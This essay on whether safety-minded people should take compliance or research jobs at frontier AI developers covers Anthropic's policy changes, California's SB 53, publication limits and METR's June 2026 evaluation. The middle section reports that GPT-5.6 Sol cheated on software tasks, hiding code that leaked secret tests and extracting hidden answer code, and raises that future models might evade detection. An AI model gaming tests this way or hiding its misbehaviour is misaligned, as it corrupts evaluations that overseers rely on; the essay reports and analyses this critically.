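Karnofsky also gives examples of how a rule can steer effort badly. Anthropic's security standard led staff to concentrate on a few measures, especially limits on how much data can leave the company's network, which make it harder to steal model weights. He has mixed feelings about that focus, and he asks whether strong protection against jailbreaks on a few topics is better than moderate protection on many. A company under a legal duty faces the same choice, and will find it easier to defend the measure named in its framework.

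The Frontier Model Forum warns that outside reviewers who only read documents see the intended design of safeguards and may miss problems in how they operate. Reviewers catch more by rerunning the developer's tests, but this requires a nearly identical model and detailed records, so good records help researchers as well as regulators.

Writing the documents can itself improve safety. Karnofsky found that Anthropic learned where its biggest weaknesses were by gathering the material for a May 2025 report on its protections. Staff who later proposed changes to the classifiers would point out that they had to explain them in the next update. This discouraged, but did not forbid, changes that increased risk.

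Deadlines can still take time away from research. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter saw this at the AI Office, where staff constantly faced urgent deadlines and nobody was assigned to study frontier AI development. They recommended a separate unit for that work. A developer could similarly protect its researchers by having programme staff assemble the filings and asking testers only for results and corrections. No developer is known to have published how many hours its testers spend on filings, so it is unclear how much research time they lose.

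Commenters on Karnofsky's post had a related dispute about evaluation work in general. One critic estimated that plans built on evaluations and company commitments had absorbed around 60% of the AI safety community's talent and funding. A commenter involved in hiring at METR replied that only two or three of its employees had worked full-time on technical AI safety before joining. Another commenter recognised about half the names on METR's staff list as people who had been around AI safety for four to eight years, and thought they would probably be working on related projects if they were not at METR.

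The METR commenter did not count staff who came straight from university, from a doctorate or from funding other people's projects, while the critics asked what those people would have done without METR. The critics' question matters more for measuring lost research but is much harder to answer. This dispute concerns evaluators, whereas most of the compliance officers and lawyers developers have advertised for come from other professions.

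Lawyers may also limit what researchers can publish. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the report before publication. METR understood the review to be a check for confidential information and did not change its conclusions or tone as a result. But it acknowledged that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

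New laws could lead lawyers either to cut uncertain safety findings or to keep them. ZwillGen, a law firm, advises developers that misleading safety disclosures may now lead to civil liability, which gives a cautious lawyer a reason to cut an uncertain finding. But leaving it out could also mislead, and SB 53 exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. The Code requires signatories to give the AI Office any available reports by outside evaluators. They must do so in a way that lets the evaluators control the publication of their findings, subject to existing confidentiality duties. Those duties may still be strict, as METR's were.

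### Did liability lead Anthropic to promise less?

A company that can be fined for breaking its framework has a reason to promise less in it. Judging by its timing, Anthropic's biggest policy change looks like an example. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) called the policy a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless the company's safeguards kept the risks acceptable. Anthropic dropped that pledge in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, less than eight weeks after SB 53 did.

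Anthropic gave several reasons for changing its policy, and liability was not one of them. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) added that the old policy's thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests did not show that the risk was high either. It also said that governments had acted slowly and that no company could meet some of the higher security requirements alone.

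Karnofsky adds that the old policy distorted Anthropic's assessment of risk. Declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold could have required a pause or very expensive safeguards, so staff had a reason to conclude that it had not. Williams and Freund find the explanation about competition convincing, but point out that it should lead Anthropic to push harder for regulation.

The documents are also evidence against a link with SB 53. Anthropic supported the bill and complies with it through its Frontier Compliance Framework, not the Responsible Scaling Policy. A footnote in version 3.0 of the policy makes the same distinction. Breaking the old pledge therefore probably would not have violated Anthropic's duty to follow the compliance framework.

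Liability could still have motivated Anthropic in another way. According to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, the law's ban on misleading statements also covers statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, so it could apply to a voluntary policy. Keeping a pledge that the company no longer intended to honour might therefore have been risky, but no available evidence shows that Anthropic acted for this reason. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge* connects the change in its headline to threats from the US Department of Defense, but it quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, giving the competition argument.

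The separation makes it easier for a developer to promise less where the law applies, by putting its ambitions in a voluntary policy and the promises it can most easily keep in the legal framework. Anthropic has less freedom to do this in Europe. A commenter on Karnofsky's post noted that signatories of the Code promise to proceed with a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. That closely resembles the pledge Anthropic dropped, although the company makes the first judgement of what is acceptable.

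Version 3.0 replaced the pledge partly with documents. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months and a roadmap of safety goals that it does not treat as hard commitments. It kept its existing protections. The new reports help explain why the company advertised in summer 2026 for people to manage them, so the weaker pledge created more documentation work.

Observers disagree about whether this was a good exchange. Williams and Freund became more positive after studying the new policy, partly because the reports cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally, but they remain concerned that the company sets its own goals, judges its own progress and needs independent review only in narrow circumstances. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), credits Anthropic with admitting the change in advance but says it broke promises that people had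 relied on. He now regards its commitments as statements of intent.

### One model with three time horizons

METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows why documented procedures cannot replace research judgement. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated on METR's software tasks. It hid code in its submissions that revealed information about the secret tests, and in one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up.

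| How METR treated cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

An invented example shows how one model can produce such different results. Suppose it makes ten attempts at a task that takes a person 100 hours. It solves the task twice without cheating, cheats five times and fails three times. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 40% (two of five) if METR discards the cheating attempts, and 70% if cheating counts as success, so it passes the 50% mark only under the last rule.

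It is unclear whether the model could have solved the task honestly in the five attempts when it cheated. Counting those attempts as either failures or successes assumes an answer. Discarding them avoids that assumption, but it left METR with no data for several informative long tasks. The upper end of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

Suppose a developer's framework required extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 50 hours. Under METR's standard method, the whole interval would fall below that threshold. A compliance officer could confirm that the testers had used the approved method, recorded the result and obtained the right signature, even though METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

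Choosing the scoring rule in advance would not have helped, because the test would still not have collected the necessary evidence. METR also found that the estimate depended on how well it detected cheating, and suspected that the wording of its instructions affected how often the model cheated. Fixing these problems requires redesigning the test.

METR instead considered scores on other benchmarks and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, and concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. It did not believe that the model could fully automate AI research or that it met OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI placed the model below even the lower High threshold. Both conclusions may be right, but METR could not draw its own directly from the test score.

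The model's cheating also needs interpretation. METR was partly reassured because OpenAI had detected and reported the misbehaviour. If future models misbehaved much less, METR could become more worried, because they might have learned to avoid detection. A compliance dashboard would probably show the lower rate as an improvement. METR says testing before release cannot settle whether models are hiding misbehaviour, because that requires deep access to a developer's internal systems. Regulators can help researchers get that access, so compliance work and safety research are partly complementary.

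### What happened under earlier laws

Studies of US employment law show how organisations can comply in form without complying in substance. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but left much unclear about what employers had to do. For *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), Lauren Edelman surveyed 346 organisations and modelled when they created equal employment offices and rules. She argued that these offices and rules were partly visible symbols of compliance, and that employers helped define compliance in ways that suited managers. Something similar could happen with frontier AI, because the state laws already draw heavily on developers' own practices.

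A dedicated post can still have an effect. *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly, 2006) used surveys and federal workforce data on 708 private workplaces from 1971 to 2002 to compare how the share of white women, black women and black men in management changed after employers adopted different diversity practices. Training and evaluations meant to reduce managers' bias were the least effective. Making particular people responsible, for example through dedicated staff or a committee, produced the broadest gains and made the other practices work better. Employers chose their own practices, so the more committed ones may have been more likely to appoint someone.

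Research on the control audits required by the Sarbanes-Oxley Act has found mixed results. In *The Effect of SOX Section 404*, Peter Iliev (2010) compared companies with close to $75 million in publicly traded shares, the threshold that determined which companies had to comply first. Those that had to comply reported their earnings more conservatively, a sign of less inflated accounts. They also paid more for audits, and the small companies lost market value.

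In *Benefits and Costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) Exemption* (2017), Weili Ge, Allison Koester and Sarah McVay studied small companies exempt from having an auditor check their controls. They estimated that some failed to disclose weak controls, and that the resulting loss of earnings exceeded the exempt companies' savings on audit fees. This suggests that outside checks find problems that companies would otherwise leave alone.

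In *Integration of Internal Control and Financial Statement Audits* (2019), Lori Shefchik Bhaskar, Joseph Schroeder and Marcy Shepardson found a problem closer to the worry about AI testers. From 2007 to 2013, small companies whose auditors checked both controls and accounts were more likely to have material errors in their accounts than small companies whose auditors checked only the accounts. This seems to be partly because auditors relied on poor control audits when checking the accounts. The companies were not randomly assigned, so other differences between them may have contributed.

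The equivalent mistake in frontier AI would be for a regulator to take a clean compliance audit as evidence that a model is safe. It would be harder to detect than in accounting, where researchers can count the companies that later correct their accounts. No comparable record shows which AI developers underestimated a catastrophic risk.

### Choosing between the two kinds of job

The difference a person makes by taking a compliance or research job is roughly how much better they would do it than the next candidate, plus the value of whatever that candidate does instead. This is hard to estimate, but it can make the job that seems less valuable the better choice. For example, an excellent evaluator who beats an equally good applicant to a research job adds little to that team, although the other applicant may strengthen another one.

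If a lawyer who had spent ten years handling medical device inspections joined a frontier developer, evaluation research would lose nothing, because the lawyer was not going to design tests. But the developer could probably find another lawyer with similar experience. The lawyer would add more by learning enough about evaluations to notice when a summary overstates the results.

A biologist who can design evaluations would probably waste a scarce skill in a job that mostly involves collecting documents, but might not in a senior review job. If the next candidate would approve the 11.3-hour figure because the paperwork was complete, a reviewer who understood the problem with it could prevent a bad decision. Whether the job is worth taking then depends on what the reviewer could do about the problem.

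An applicant can ask in an interview whom the post reports to, whether its holder can read raw transcripts, whether they can delay a launch, and what happened the last time someone in the role objected. A company that cannot give an example of an objection may never have had a serious disagreement, or it may have hired people to describe decisions that others had already made.

Research also has limits, because even a good evaluation can finish too late to affect the release it was meant to inform. Anthropic says the results of an extensive laboratory trial it supported on biological risk remain ambiguous, partly because more powerful models appear before such studies finish. Someone who could make these tests faster or more conclusive would be hard to replace, which is a strong reason for them to choose research.

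People who are early in their careers, or good at both testing and compliance, have another reason to start with testing. An evaluator could later learn the law and apply for either kind of job, but a compliance officer without a technical background would have much more to learn before designing tests.
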